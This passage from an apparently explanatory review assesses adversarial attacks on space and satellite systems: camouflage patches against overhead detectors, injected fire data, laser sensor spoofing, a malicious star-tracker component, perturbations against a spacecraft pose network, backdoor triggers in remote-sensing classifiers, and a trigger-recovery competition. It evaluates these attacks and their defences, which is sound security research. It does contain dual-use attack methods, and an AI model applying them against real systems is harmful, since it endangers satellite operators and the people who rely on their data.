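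Woo and Lee reached the same conclusion from objectness scores, but their precision figures contradict it. In all six of their comparisons, patches designed with simulated weather lowered the detector's precision more than patches designed without it. On clear pictures, for example, a roof patch designed with weather reduced precision to 4.1%, compared with 6.0% for one designed without. Simulating weather might therefore help an attacker who wants fewer detections. However, fog drawn on a drone picture only crudely approximates a satellite's view through the whole atmosphere.

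### From drone height to orbit

The photographs of patterns in these trials came from a building, from drones and from a camera near model cars, and none came from orbit. Hartnett and colleagues used satellite images, but only for training and for attacks on screen.

In a satellite picture at 0.3 metres per pixel, Du's roof patch would cover about four pixels by three, and the strips would be narrower than one pixel. The desert patch would cover four pixels by four, and a 2-metre decal would be less than seven pixels wide. In Shrestha's simulation, the decal's success rate had already fallen to 3.6% when each pixel covered 7 to 9 centimetres, less than a third of the width a satellite pixel would cover.

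This makes it doubtful that a patch on a car would work from orbit, but no trial here tested that or a larger pattern on a roof or ship's deck.

### Whether a patch gives itself away

A patch that hides an object from a detector may also make the object conspicuous. *The Weaknesses of Adversarial Camouflage in Overhead Imagery* (Van Etten, 2022) examines this drawback. It was written for IQT Labs, part of In-Q-Tel (IQT), a non-profit investor that serves US intelligence agencies. In a post on the early results, IQT accepts that patches may fool object detectors but says that their presence is "easily uncovered", and so questions whether they are camouflage at all.

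As with the patterned ship's deck described earlier, a patch's visibility in the image matters only if someone opens the image or the operator trains a second network to search for patches. Some patches also show up in the output of the detector they attack. When Hartnett's patches worked on screen, they filled the area they covered with false detections, which an analyst would probably notice. Du's patches instead lowered the detector's scores, which could leave its list of detections empty.

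Attackers could also put patches on many vehicles, or on empty ground, so that finding one would not reveal which vehicle mattered. This would cost more than using a single patch and would alert the operator to the attack.

Researchers usually respond to IQT's objection by making the pattern look natural. Shrestha and colleagues cite one team that made an aerial patch look like rust and others that used natural textures. For their own decal, they started with an ordinary cargo marking and used the program to recolour it within limits. They also restricted fine detail, sharp changes of colour and the choice of inks.

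Together these limits made the patches much less effective. With a 1.2-metre patch, success against SegFormer-B0 fell from 4.2% without limits to 0.1% with all of them. With a 2-metre patch in nearly vertical views, it fell from 55.5% to 22.3%, even though the program ran twice as many steps on the restricted patch. The natural appearance does not account for all of this loss, because any printed patch must use real inks and loses fine detail at a distance. Still, the limits cut the number of values the program could adjust for the smaller patch from 196,608 to 378.

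Milder changes can weaken an attack much less. Woo and Lee varied how strongly their program smoothed the strips, and measured the average drop in objectness score on screen. The drop was 33% with no smoothing, and 81% and 79% with the two moderate settings that they judged less unnatural, so moderate smoothing strengthened the attack. The strongest setting made the strips almost uniform in colour, and the drop was 47%. In the cloud-detector study, hill camouflage also weakened the painted square's effect only a little, though desert camouflage weakened it more.

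These results show that some patterns can be made smoother or more ordinary in colour without losing much of their effect, but they do not show that people or patch-finding networks would overlook them. Woo and Lee judged appearance themselves, and Shrestha's team limited the colours without testing whether viewers would take the decal for a cargo marking. Shrestha and colleagues suggest that defences which search for sharp detail may work less well against their smoother decal, but they tested no defence. For vehicles, the reply to IQT therefore comes with a measured loss of effectiveness and no measured gain in concealment.

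A natural-looking patch should also be compared with simpler ways to hide a vehicle. Hartnett and colleagues argue that an adversarial patch deserves attention as a threat only if it works at least about as well as ordinary camouflage or decoys. A plain tarpaulin, for example, requires no knowledge of the detector and looks unremarkable in many car parks. None of the three field trials included one for comparison.

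## System tests with false signals and simulated spacecraft

In a system test, researchers feed false data into one part of a larger system to see whether software accepts it, what an operator sees or where a spacecraft goes. Laboratory and field experiments stop at the neural network's output. System tests mostly use simulators and copies of real software, since few operators would let anyone attack a working satellite. Some of the tested systems contain no neural network, but they handle the kind of data that networks rely on.

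### Invented and missing fires

NASA publishes maps of active fires in near real time, with a confidence value for each fire, to users in more than 160 countries. Part of the data comes from Terra and Aqua, satellites launched in 1999 and 2002 that record visible and infrared light. Their downlink is not authenticated, so a receiver has no cryptographic proof of who sent the data. NASA left the link open so that scientists could set up their own receivers. Some satellites launched as recently as 2022 also lack authentication.

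A transmitter near a ground station could in principle drown out such a satellite's signal with a stronger false one. In *Firefly*, Salkield, Köhler and colleagues (2023) examined what would then happen to the false data. They installed the processing software NASA uses and downloaded raw sensor data from the 2015 California fires. They changed two infrared channels, converted the data back to the form the satellite transmits, and ran it through the software.

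The resulting maps showed false fires, either along chosen rows of the image or scattered across all of it. The team also hid every real fire by evening out the infrared readings.

The invented fires had to pass several checks. The software locates each reading by matching the visible image with a terrain map, so an attacker who made up a whole scene would probably get the locations wrong. Starting from genuine archive data avoids this problem. The fire detector then reports a fire only if a spot is hotter than its surroundings and is not in water, and it also tries to tell smoke from cloud. An attacker who only wants to hide a fire can ignore these rules, so Salkield and colleagues consider hiding fires much easier to do live than inventing them. They also crashed the software with malformed data, losing the observations it was processing.

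The team fed files to software in a laboratory and left trials with a receiving dish to future work. They therefore assumed that a receiver would accept a false signal and tested only what happens afterward. They estimate that the radio equipment would cost less than 1,000 dollars, but they did not test a transmitter. Terra and Aqua also send data through NASA's relay satellites, so an attacker beside one ground station might leave another copy intact. The team suggests comparing the data that several stations receive.

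The fire detector also uses fixed rules rather than trained weights. The altered readings contained the heat pattern of a real fire, so a good neural network would probably have reported fires too, even though the readings were not adversarial examples. Firefly shows false data passing plausibility checks, but it does not show a neural network failing. It provides maps of one region and no success rate.

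### Lasers and sun sensors

An attacker could also deceive the sensor itself. Many satellites carry small light detectors that face different ways. Software compares their readings to calculate the Sun's rough direction, which the satellite uses to control its orientation.

Suppose two detectors point 45 degrees to the left and right of straight ahead. If the Sun is straight ahead, each reads about 71% of what it would read facing the Sun directly. If a laser raises the left reading from 71% to 91%, the calculation places the Sun about 7 degrees to the left. A simple range check would accept both readings, and the satellite may turn to correct an error that does not exist.

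Cyr, Long and colleagues (2023), in *Position Paper: Space System Threat Models Must Account for Satellite Sensor Spoofing*, argue that lasers could spoof the sensors of satellites in orbit. The paper analyses possible attacks and open problems but reports no experiments. It combines aerospace research showing that lasers can jam or damage satellite detectors with security research showing that light can produce chosen false readings in sensors on Earth, though only from less than 100 metres away.

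The distance to a satellite is thousands of times greater. Far from the laser, the beam's intensity falls with the square of the distance, so a satellite ten times as far away receives a hundredth of the intensity. From the ground, the attacker must also keep the beam on a satellite that crosses the sky in a few minutes, while the atmosphere scatters the light and makes it flicker. Spoofing needs finer control than jamming, and powerful lasers are harder to control precisely. Cyr and colleagues nevertheless rate the skill needed to spoof a sun sensor as only moderate, compared with high for a star tracker or a main camera, though these ratings are informed guesses that have not been tested.

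The attacker would need only a suitable laser and a clear line of sight, not access to the satellite's computers. Sun sensors do not need a neural network, but the same light could reach a camera whose pictures go to one. According to Cyr and colleagues, a weak beam would affect the few pixels that show its source, and a stronger one would spread glare across much of the picture. They suggest that an attacker might one day use these effects to hide or alter objects in the picture.

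### False readings from inside a satellite

A star tracker is a camera that works out which way a satellite is facing by matching the stars in its images to a catalogue. In *Silent Subversion*, Vanlyssel, Roman and Anwar (2026) simulated an attack in which another component, bought from an outside supplier, sends false star-tracker readings from inside the satellite.

The experiment used NASA's simulator for small satellites. The flight software was NASA's core Flight System, an open-source framework that real missions also use, and the ground-control software was a real product. The satellite, the star tracker and the radio link were simulated. The malicious component performed an ordinary function during testing and became active only after it had run for a long time.

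The component then switched off the simulated star tracker and sent false readings in the same format and at the same rate of one per second. The ground software displayed them as genuine and gave no warning. The operator's commands to switch the tracker on or off still seemed to work, because the component also falsified the status reports. The ground logs did not record messages between components on the satellite, so an investigator with only those logs could not have told which readings were false.

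This is good evidence that the software checked whether a message was well-formed but not which component sent it. The study provides much less evidence about how the false readings would affect a satellite. Vanlyssel and colleagues did not measure whether the satellite would turn the wrong way, or how large an error that would take, and left both to future hardware tests. They also did not compare the readings with other evidence, such as the sun sensor or main camera images, which might show that the satellite was facing another way.

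To carry out the attack, someone at the supplier, or someone who intercepts the component in transit, must alter it before launch and know in detail how the star tracker communicates. The team acknowledges that it did not assess how often anyone could get such access.

This simulation did not include a neural network either. But if a satellite calculates the map coordinates of its own images, a false orientation could make it report the wrong location for an object that the network detected correctly, such as a ship.

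### Attacks on learning software

*Adversarial Machine Learning Threats to Spacecraft* (Thummala, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) reports attacks on machine learning programs. The researchers also used NASA's core Flight System and a NASA research platform for testing artificial intelligence in simulated flight software.

Their first target was a simple regression model, which predicts one number from several others. It learned from real measurements that NASA's landing sensors had made on a suborbital flight of New Shepard, the reusable rocket of the American company Blue Origin. From some velocities and angles, it predicted one part of the vehicle's change in velocity. The attack left the data alone and raised the learning rate, which sets how far the model's weights move at each training step:

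new weight = old weight − η × slope of the loss,

where η is the learning rate. Suppose the loss is *w*², so that the best value of the weight *w* is zero. The slope is 2*w*, and each step multiplies *w* by 1 − 2η. With a learning rate of 0.1, the weight shrinks by 20% at every step. With a rate of 1.1, it changes sign and grows by 20%, so training moves it ever further from the right value.

The same thing happened to the flight model. Its average squared error was close to zero at a learning rate of 0.001. After the malicious program raised the rate to between 0.5 and 0.9 and retrained the model, the error rose to between 1.2 × 10²⁵ and 8.8 × 10²⁵. The higher figure corresponds to errors of about nine trillion units in a predicted change of velocity. Almost any range check would reject errors that large, so this attack disables the model but does not produce a believable wrong answer. The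 study did not use the predictions to steer a simulated vehicle, so it does not show whether one would have crashed.

The second target was a classifier that looked for craters in real footage from the landing of NASA's Perseverance rover on Mars. The classifier stood in for the rover's own navigation system. A malicious program between the camera and the classifier replaced each pixel value with a random number from a Poisson distribution, which describes the natural variation in the number of photons a detector counts. If the original value is 100, most new values lie between 90 and 110.

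Before the attack, the classifier found craters with scores above 50%. Afterwards it found none in the example that Thummala and colleagues show, but they do not report a rate over many pictures. The resulting empty list could look normal. The noise was random and did not depend on the classifier's weights, so in a network that handles ordinary noise well, most of the changes should cancel out, as they did in the linear ship detector. The failure is therefore better evidence that this classifier handled noise badly than that it was vulnerable to adversarial examples. The team notes that the fast gradient sign method would have made less visible changes.

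Both attacks require someone to install malicious software on the spacecraft. Thummala and colleagues expect an attacker with that much control to corrupt or delete the model rather than subtly change its input.

### Judging position from a camera

A team at City St George's, University of London, and ESA attacked a neural network with a calculated perturbation and followed the effect through a simulated spacecraft manoeuvre. The network estimates pose (position and orientation) so that one spacecraft can approach another using a single camera. Wang, Aouf and colleagues (2025) describe the ESA-funded project in *Robust adversarial attacks detection for deep learning based relative pose estimation*. They believe it is the first study of its kind, although Thummala's paper mentions a study by Anita Khadka and co-workers that had also attacked a pose-estimation program.

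The network condenses a colour picture of 744 by 480 pixels to 1,000 intermediate numbers, then uses these to calculate three numbers for position and six for orientation. Engineers often describe an orientation with a quaternion, a set of four numbers, but a quaternion and its negative describe the same orientation. The network uses six numbers instead so that each picture doesn't have two right answers.

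The team trained the network to reduce

exp(−2*a*) · *P* + exp(−2*b*) · *R* + 2(*a* + *b*),

where *P* is the error in position and *R* the error in orientation. Training also adjusts *a* and *b* to balance the two errors. Without the last term, it could make the loss tiny simply by raising *a* and *b*.

All the pictures came from 3D modelling software. They show Jason-1, a real satellite, as a camera approaches it from 60 metres to 10 metres along 13 paths, with 2,500 pictures per path. The team trained on 80% of the pictures and tested on the rest. The average error was 0.49 metres in position and 0.68 degrees in orientation. This test was fairly easy because the camera moved only about 2 centimetres between neighbouring pictures on a path, so almost every test picture probably had a nearly identical picture in the training set.

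Wang and colleagues then applied the fast gradient sign method to the pictures, with perturbation budgets from 0.01 to 1. In an 8-bit image, a budget of 0.01 moves each value by between two and three brightness steps, and 0.05 moves it by about 13. A budget of 0.5 moves each value by half the full range, which anyone looking at the picture would notice.

The position error grew with the attack budget. The orientation error hardly changed for budgets up to 0.1 but rose steeply above 0.3. The attack was non-targeted; an attacker who wanted to cause a collision would also have to choose the direction of the error.

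For this attack, the attacker must have the network's weights and be able to change each picture after the camera takes it and before the network receives it. The formula also uses the true pose, which the researchers knew exactly because they had created the scene. A real attacker would have to estimate it.

### From wrong estimates to missed approaches

An error in one picture may not matter if the next picture corrects it. To test this, the team connected the network to a simple steering program that brings the simulated craft from 60 metres to 10 metres from the satellite, with a tolerance of 1 metre. They started the attack at six distances, from 60 metres down to 10, and continued it for 5, 10, 15 or 20 consecutive pictures. The table shows how many of the six starting distances resulted in the craft missing its goal.

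| Perturbation budget | 5 pictures | 10 pictures | 15 pictures | 20 pictures | All 24 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 13 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 2 | 5 | 6 | 13 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.05 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
| 0.01 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Attacks caused more misses when they lasted longer or started closer to the satellite. At a budget of 0.05, for example, 10 altered pictures caused a miss only if the attack began at 20 metres or less. After a short attack that starts far away, the spacecraft still has many unaltered pictures it can use to correct its course.

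The faintest perturbation never caused a miss. Surprisingly, a budget of 0.05 caused 10 misses, while 0.1 caused only 2. Wang and colleagues do not explain this. The single step of the fast gradient sign method may have overshot the most damaging change, but they report only one outcome for each combination, so the difference may also be partly due to chance.

The steering program may exaggerate the danger. While the craft is more than a metre from its goal, the program calculates

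new position = estimated position − 1 metre.

Taken literally, this places the craft at the network's estimated position and then moves it one metre closer. If the estimate were wrong by 5 metres, the simulated craft would jump 5 metres at once, although its stated top speed is 1 metre per second. This could explain why 20 altered pictures at the largest budgets caused a miss even when the attack began at 60 metres, which left the craft a long way to recover. A large jump could have put the craft outside the range of positions the network was trained on.

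A real spacecraft would keep moving much as before until its thrusters changed its course, and its engineers would probably combine the camera with other sensors and reject sudden jumps in the estimates. The simulated steering program had only the network's latest estimate. The simulation is therefore reasonable evidence that a wrong estimate can spoil a spacecraft's approach when it depends entirely on one network, but the number of altered pictures needed may be very different on a real mission.

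### Spotting the attack

The team's detector leaves the picture aside and examines how the network reached its answer. It uses SHAP values, which divide an answer among the numbers that produced it. The method comes from game theory, where it divides a payoff fairly among players who contributed different amounts. For each output of the pose network,

output = average output + *φ*₁ + *φ*₂ + … + *φ*₁₀₀₀,

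where *φ*₁ is the contribution of the first of the 1,000 intermediate numbers, and so on. The average comes from 1,000 training pictures. If the network normally gives a distance of 35 metres and now gives 30, the contributions add up to about −5. An altered picture might also give 30 metres, but through an unusual combination of contributions, and the detector looks for such combinations.

Using the intermediate numbers takes much less computation than using the picture, which has 1,071,360 input values. Wang and colleagues think this could make the method fast enough to use in flight, but they give no timings.

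With nine outputs, each picture produces 9,000 SHAP values. A second neural network, a long short-term memory (LSTM) network, uses them to classify the picture as attacked or not. Engineers often use LSTM networks for data that changes over time, but according to the published design, this one processes the nine outputs of a single picture one after another. It therefore could not detect an implausible jump in the craft's position since the last picture, which may be one of the simplest signs of a false estimate. Quadir, who wrote the university's news article about the study, instead describes the network as comparing successive images.

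The researchers trained the detector on SHAP values from 15,000 unaltered and 15,000 altered pictures, keeping a fifth for testing. They then tested the whole system on three simulated approaches and later on laboratory photographs. Accuracy here is the share of all pictures, altered or not, that the detector classified correctly.

| Perturbation budget | Simulated approaches | Laboratory photographs |
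|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.3 | 99.99% | 100% |
| 0.1 | 99.97% | 100% |
| 0.05 | 99.99% | 98.44% |
| 0.01 | 97.67% | 90.44% |

The study gives averages of 99.21% and 96.29%, which match the averages for the three smallest budgets alone. Over all five budgets, the averages would be 99.52% and 97.78%, so the published figures slightly understate the detector's performance.

Wang and colleagues do not report missed attacks and false alarms separately, but their figures allow an estimate. In the laboratory test, each unaltered picture had a 20% chance of starting an attack, which then continued for the next 10 pictures, so attacks covered about 70% of all pictures. The detector made no mistakes at the three largest budgets, so it raised no false alarms there. Its mistakes at a budget of 0.01 were therefore probably missed attacks, which would mean it missed about 13% of the altered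 pictures.

The absence of false alarms is encouraging, but each laboratory run included only about 600 unaltered pictures, so the true rate could still be as high as 0.5%. At the laboratory camera's 30 pictures per second, that rate would produce a false alarm about every seven seconds. On a real mission, where attacks would be rare or absent, nearly all alarms might be false.

The detector also trained on the same kind of attack, with the same five budgets, that it later had to find, which is an advantage a defender could not count on. The team did not test it against other attack methods or against an adaptive attack, in which the attacker knows about the detector and designs the perturbation to keep the SHAP values looking ordinary.

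### Photographs of a model satellite

For the laboratory photographs, the researchers built a one-ninth-scale model of Jason-1. A robot arm moved a camera towards it while a motion-capture system recorded the true positions. The researchers took 2,250 photographs at distances equivalent to about 51 to 17 metres from the full-size satellite. The photographs do not cover the last few metres of the approach, where the simulated attacks were most effective.

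They also retrained the pose network on computer-generated images of the model and replaced the background of each photograph with black. The photographs contained real camera noise and lighting, but they did not test the network with the Earth behind the satellite.

ESA's project summary, *Explainable Secure Deep Learning Software for Spacecraft GNC Systems* (2024), reports a position error of about 1.43 metres on unaltered photographs, almost three times the error in the first simulation. (GNC stands for guidance, navigation and control.) The orientation error was smaller than before, probably because the model did not rotate.

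Altering the photographs greatly increased the position error, while the orientation error stayed below about 1 degree. The faintest perturbation, 0.01, which the detector caught least reliably, affected the position estimate more than it had in the simulation. It never caused a miss in the simulation, but that result may therefore not hold for real photographs. The team did not connect the photographs to the steering program, so the study does not show whether the craft would have missed.

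In another test, reported in ESA's summary but not in the journal article, the researchers projected the calculated pattern onto the model. This was the project's only test in which the camera itself recorded the attack. The detector's average rate of correct detection fell to 80%. ESA suggests that lighting and the camera's image processing may explain the drop.

The summary does not include how far the projected pattern shifted the position estimate. The fall to 80% could mean that the detector missed an effective attack, or that so little of the pattern survived that there was not much to detect. An attacker in orbit would also have to project the pattern onto a moving satellite in bright sunlight, or put it there another way. Using a projector removes the need to break into the onboard computer, but the attacker still needs the network's weights to calculate the pattern.

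### A simulated Mars landing

The same project included a spacecraft that lands on Mars using only a camera. The tests were entirely simulated because the team could not recreate the landing site in the laboratory. Three networks control the spacecraft in turn, one above 400 metres, the next from 400 to 30 metres, and the last from 30 metres to the ground. The team trained them with reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and receives rewards for good results. Without an attack, all 300 test landings succeeded.

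The lander still met its position and speed targets in every test at a perturbation budget of 1/255. Larger perturbations made landings worse, but ESA's summary does not include the number of failures. Detection was least reliable at the smallest budget, where missed attacks did no harm.

The team compared two detectors, an LSTM network and a transformer, that both took SHAP values as input. When the attack continued until touchdown, the LSTM was right 96.06% of the time and the transformer 97.89%. When the attack lasted only 30 time steps, the figures fell to 90.16% and 92.92%.

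Short attacks were harder to judge because, by the time they stopped, they had pushed the lander into positions that had never occurred in training. The images were genuine again but unfamiliar, and the detectors had to distinguish them from altered ones. A harmless fault or an unexpected gust of wind could cause the same confusion on a real mission.

Neither ESA's summary nor the journal article reports any test of what a spacecraft should do once the detector raises an alarm. Ziwei Wang, the study's lead author, told Quadir that the team was working on reducing the effect of attacks as well as detecting them. A craft approaching a satellite could perhaps stop or back away until its pictures were reliable again. The simulated lander cannot do either, because it is already falling and has no other sensor to steer by.

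## Experiments with corrupted training data

In most experiments so far, the attacker changes the inputs to a trained network but not the network itself. In a backdoor attack, the attacker instead corrupts the network during training and later activates the fault with a trigger, which can be as simple as a small white square.

### How a backdoor passes an accuracy test

The attacker takes some of the training pictures, adds the trigger to each one, and replaces its label with the class the network should report. For a trigger that covers part of the picture, the altered picture is

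x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · Δ,

where Δ is the trigger pattern and m is 1 for the pixels it covers and 0 elsewhere. Training then reduces the loss over all the pictures, altered or not. On the unaltered ones, the network has to learn what rivers and motorways look like. On the altered ones it can use an easier rule, because the trigger alone predicts the label. A typical network has enough weights to learn both.

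Developers normally measure accuracy on pictures they kept out of training. If none of these contains the trigger, the network never applies the rule it learned for the trigger, and the customer sees the same accuracy that a sound network would have scored. Researchers therefore report both clean accuracy, the share of ordinary pictures that the network labels correctly, and the triggered success rate, the share of pictures with the trigger that produce the wrong answer the attacker wanted. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) lists the attacker's matching goals as leaving normal performance unharmed and succeeding often when the trigger appears.

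### A white square in Sentinel-2 images

In *Sub-Band Backdoor Attack in Remote Sensing Imagery*, Islam, Wu and colleagues (2024) used EuroSAT, a collection of about 27,000 Sentinel-2 images in ten classes. Each image has 13 bands and measures 64 by 64 pixels. The team altered 10% of the training images in every class by adding a white square to the bottom right corner of all 13 bands and labelling the altered images "river". They repeated this with squares from 2 to 10 pixels wide.

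A small four-layer network had a clean accuracy of 93% without a backdoor and between 91% and 93% with one, depending on the size of the square. A larger network, ResNet-56, scored 96% without a backdoor and 96% to 97% with one. The triggered success rate was 100% for both networks at every size, including the smallest, which covers only four of the image's 4,096 pixels.

That smallest square would be 20 metres wide on the ground, about the size of a large roof, but painting a roof white would probably not activate the backdoor. In the team's images, the square always sits in the same corner of the tile, and an outsider cannot choose where an operator's software cuts the tiles. The square is also at full brightness in every band, including the band for detecting thin cloud, where water vapour hides most of the ground from the sensor. An attacker would probably have to edit the image file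 instead.

### Searching image classifiers for triggers

Islam's team then tried eight published defences. One of them, Neural Cleanse, searches for the smallest pattern that makes a network assign every picture to a given class. It does this for each class, and if one class needs a much smaller pattern than the others, it reports a backdoor. It found the backdoor in five of the nine EfficientNet versions (one version for each size of square), but failed in most versions of the other networks. Four other detection methods, tested on the small network, succeeded in only 6 of 36 cases. Fine-pruning, which removes the neurons that contribute least to normal classification and then retrains the network, never removed the backdoor.

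The team also put the square in only some of the bands. They used a program to estimate which bands matter most when the network recognises a river, and it selected six. Whether the square was in these six bands or the other seven, clean accuracy stayed between 91% and 94% and triggered success was at least 99%.

The choice of bands had a larger effect on the defences. STRIP alters each incoming image in several ways and looks for outputs that hardly change, because a strong trigger tends to keep the output the same. In a separate test, the researchers tried to repair the network by training it on correctly labelled images to which they had added the pattern recovered by Neural Cleanse.

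| Bands with the square | Sizes at which STRIP worked | Triggered success after repair (median of nine sizes) |
|---|---|---|
| All 13 | 6 of 9 | 18% |
| The 7 less important | 5 of 9 | 24% |
| The 6 most important | 3 of 9 | 98% |

Islam and colleagues conclude that no method could defend against the attack on selected bands, but in their own results STRIP worked in some of those cases, and the repair greatly weakened most of the triggers in the less important bands. However, the team knew which class was the target and repaired that one. An operator whose detector had found nothing would not know which class to repair, or that the network needed repair.

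### A trigger spread across the picture

A white square is easy to see in a training picture. Dräger, Xu and Ghamisi (2022), in *Backdoor Attacks for Remote Sensing Data with Wavelet Transform*, designed a fainter trigger. A wavelet transform separates a picture into broad variations in brightness and fine detail. The attack leaves the detail alone and changes only the broad part:

new broad part = 0.6 × original + 0.4 × trigger.

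The trigger is an average of ten pictures from different classes, like the decoy in Xu and Ghamisi's earlier attack. The team altered 30% of the training pictures and changed each one's label to the next class on the list. For segmentation networks, they changed every pixel's label in the same way. The table shows accuracy for the classifier ResNet18 and mean F1 for the two segmentation networks.

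| Network and images | Clean score, no backdoor | Clean score, backdoor | Wrong answers with the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, UCM | 95.7% | 92.2% | 73.3% of pictures |
| ResNet18, AID | 94.7% | 91.7% | 96.2% of pictures |
| U-Net, Zurich | 77.1% | 75.2% | 87.4% of pixels |
| PSPNet, Zurich | 77.9% | 76.8% | 90.0% of pixels |

Only the Zurich pictures are known to come from a satellite, and the team had just 15 of them for training.

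The success rates are less clear than Islam's because they count any wrong label, including mistakes the network would have made anyway. The study also doesn't report results for an unpoisoned network on pictures with the trigger. Replacing 40% of a picture's broad brightness pattern might cause errors in an unpoisoned network too, so the backdoor may not be responsible for some of the errors.

The loss of clean accuracy was also greater. A customer who expected 95.7% might question a score of 92.2%, but one with no baseline probably would not. With a much fainter trigger (a weight of 0.1 instead of 0.4), clean accuracy on UCM was about 92% when 10% of the training pictures were altered and about 63% when 40% were altered. A faint trigger is hard to learn, and an attacker who compensates by altering more pictures can cause a drop in accuracy that an ordinary test would reveal. Dräger and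 colleagues did not test any defences.

### The Trojan Horse Hunt

Backdoors can also affect models that process spacecraft telemetry, the readings a satellite sends about its own condition. ESA is developing models that forecast these readings so its controllers can spot trouble early. *Trojan Horse Hunt in Time Series Forecasting for Space Operations* (Kotowski, Wilczyński and colleagues, 2025) announced a public competition to recover triggers hidden in such models. The competition ran on the data-science website Kaggle from May to August 2025 as part of an ESA-funded project.

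The data came from three channels of a real ESA mission over 14 years, averaged into 736,417 steps of 10 minutes. The organisers trained a clean model of a type called N-HiTS, which ESA's operations centre is considering for operational use. It reads 400 steps, almost three days of telemetry, and forecasts the next 400. They then made 45 altered copies by training the clean model further. Each trigger was a pattern 75 steps long, or 12.5 hours, that the attacker adds to the telemetry. If X is the recent telemetry and T the trigger, the altered model should satisfy

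forecast(X) ≈ clean forecast(X),

forecast(X + T) ≈ clean forecast(X) + T.

The model behaves normally until the trigger appears, then predicts that the same pattern will occur again. The competition's organisers warn that an attacker could imitate the telemetry of a particular event to make the model forecast that event repeatedly and, in the worst case, keep sending the spacecraft into its protective safe mode. The competition did not test this, since no controller or spacecraft acted on the forecasts.

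Entrants received the clean data, the clean model and the 45 altered copies, but not the poisoned data. They knew how long the triggers were and that the models would repeat them, but not their shapes. This imitates the situation of an auditor who has to approve a subcontractor's updated model without seeing its training data. The auditor needs the shape of the trigger as well as a warning, because a model can also learn an unusual response from a harmless new sequence of commands, and only an engineer who sees the pattern can distinguish that from a trigger.

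An entry's score for each model was the average, over the trigger's 225 values (75 steps in three channels), of

min(|true value − recovered value| / R, 1),

where R is the range of the true trigger, extended to include zero if necessary. A perfect answer scores 0. The final ranking used 30 of the 45 models, and entrants did not know which ones.

Kotowski, Shendy and colleagues (2026) report in *Trojan horse hunt in deep forecasting models* that half of the 217 teams did better than an answer of all zeros, and 34% beat the organisers' method, an adaptation of Neural Cleanse.

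| Entry | Score | Computing time for all 45 models |
|---|---|---|
| All zeros | 0.173 | None |
| Organisers' method | 0.150 | 42 minutes |
| Second place | 0.051 | 1 hour 2 minutes |
| Winner | 0.044 | 13 hours 7 minutes |

The all-zero answer scores fairly well because many triggers affect only one or two of the three channels, so zero is correct for the rest. The winner's error was about three quarters lower than that of the all-zero answer.

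The winning program first tried 35 simple shapes, such as steps and waves, and adjusted the most promising one. It measured the model's response to a candidate trigger *d* as

G(d) = forecast(X + d) − forecast(X),

and searched for the *d* that gave the largest value of

|G(d)| / (|G(d) − d|^1.3 + 0.0001).

The score is higher when the response is strong, which increases the numerator, and when it closely matches the candidate, which reduces the denominator. An empty trigger produces no response and scores zero, so the search avoids it. As a shortcut, the program then replaced *d* with G(d) several times, which can bring a good guess closer to the true trigger T because G(T) is approximately T.

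One trigger was a rapid random oscillation, included to test whether the methods could recover a pattern that nobody would guess. The winner and the third-placed team both reproduced it closely, which is good evidence that the best programs did more than try familiar shapes. Some of the remaining error would hardly matter to an auditor. For example, the top three teams found the right shape for one wave-shaped trigger but placed it slightly too early or late, partly because the model also responded to shifted versions of it.

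The test for false alarms was much weaker. Only one of the 45 copies had no backdoor, and the second-place team set its answer for that model to zero by hand after its program failed to converge on a pattern. An agency that checks every update needs to know how often a method reports triggers in models without a backdoor, and one example is too few to estimate that rate.

The methods also depend on what the organisers revealed. The winner's formula works only if the model responds to a trigger by copying it, and a real attacker could choose a different response. Kotowski and colleagues accept that these searches would not scale well to triggers of unknown length or with varying delays. They had expected some leading entries to compare the weights of the clean and altered models, but none of the seven top teams whose methods they describe did.

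### Small datasets, shared models and updates

Labelled satellite images are scarce, so a small number of altered pictures can make up a large share of a training set. Dräger's team trained on 1,050 UCM pictures, so 315 altered pictures would make up 30% of the set. Scarcity also encourages developers to use other people's data. *Systematic Evaluation of Backdoor Data Poisoning Attacks on Image Classifiers* (2020) warns about public data of uncertain origin and tests further training on a small amount of trusted data as a remedy. A developer with few labelled images has fewer to set aside for this further training or for a separate test.

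Developers who use pretrained models take weights as well as data from outside sources. Bai's experiments showed that a public model can pass on an accidental weakness to the classifiers built on it, and a deliberate backdoor might spread the same way. Neither satellite study tested whether a backdoor spreads this way, because both used each backdoored network for the task it was trained on. Replacing the list of classes and retraining the network might weaken or remove the backdoor.

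Operators must keep retraining telemetry models as equipment ages and missions change, and each update gives an attacker another chance to corrupt the training data. The competition's organisers planted every backdoor by updating a clean model. They altered almost six months of telemetry, which contained the trigger more than 50 times. This was one thirtieth of the full 14-year record but half the data used for the update. Spoofing a radio link that often without being noticed would be difficult, so an attacker would probably find it easier to edit the stored record.

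### What access the attacker needs

The survey *Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition* (2024) distinguishes attackers who can change only the training data from those who control the training itself. Dräger's attack requires changing only the data. Islam's team assumed an attacker who controls training, as a contractor would, and so did the competition's organisers. The organisers stopped each update once the trigger worked and discarded triggers that failed, so the 45 models are not evidence of how often such an attack would succeed.

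| Attack | Access during training | Access during use | Knowledge of the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial example in a stored image | None | The image file | Weights, query results or a substitute |
| Backdoor through training data | Pictures and labels | The image file or the scene, to add the trigger | None, if the trigger is easy to learn |
| Backdoor through control of training | Data, settings and weights | The image file or the scene, to add the trigger | Full |

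An attacker who uses a backdoor must still get the trigger into the input, but this step is simpler because the same trigger works on any picture and requires no calculation at the time of the attack. In these image experiments, the researchers added the trigger to files, not to real scenes.

The researchers also gave themselves access to the training process, so their success rates apply only to attackers who already have that access. The experiments do not show how often anyone could infiltrate a contractor, replace a public dataset or alter an archive, or whether routine checks would catch the change. In Islam's training set, about 9% of the pictures had an obviously wrong label, such as "river" on a picture of a motorway. Someone checking 50 random pictures would have about a 99% chance of seeing at least one of these. But a customer who buys a finished model may never receive the training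 pictures, and some backdoor attacks on other kinds of images leave the labels correct.

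## Incidents in operation and expert risk assessments

The attacks described so far all come from researchers testing systems for weaknesses. To confirm that an adversarial example had misled a satellite analysis system in operational use, investigators would have to show that someone altered the input deliberately and that the change caused the network's wrong answer. They would normally need the altered data, the network, and either the original data or another view of the same place.

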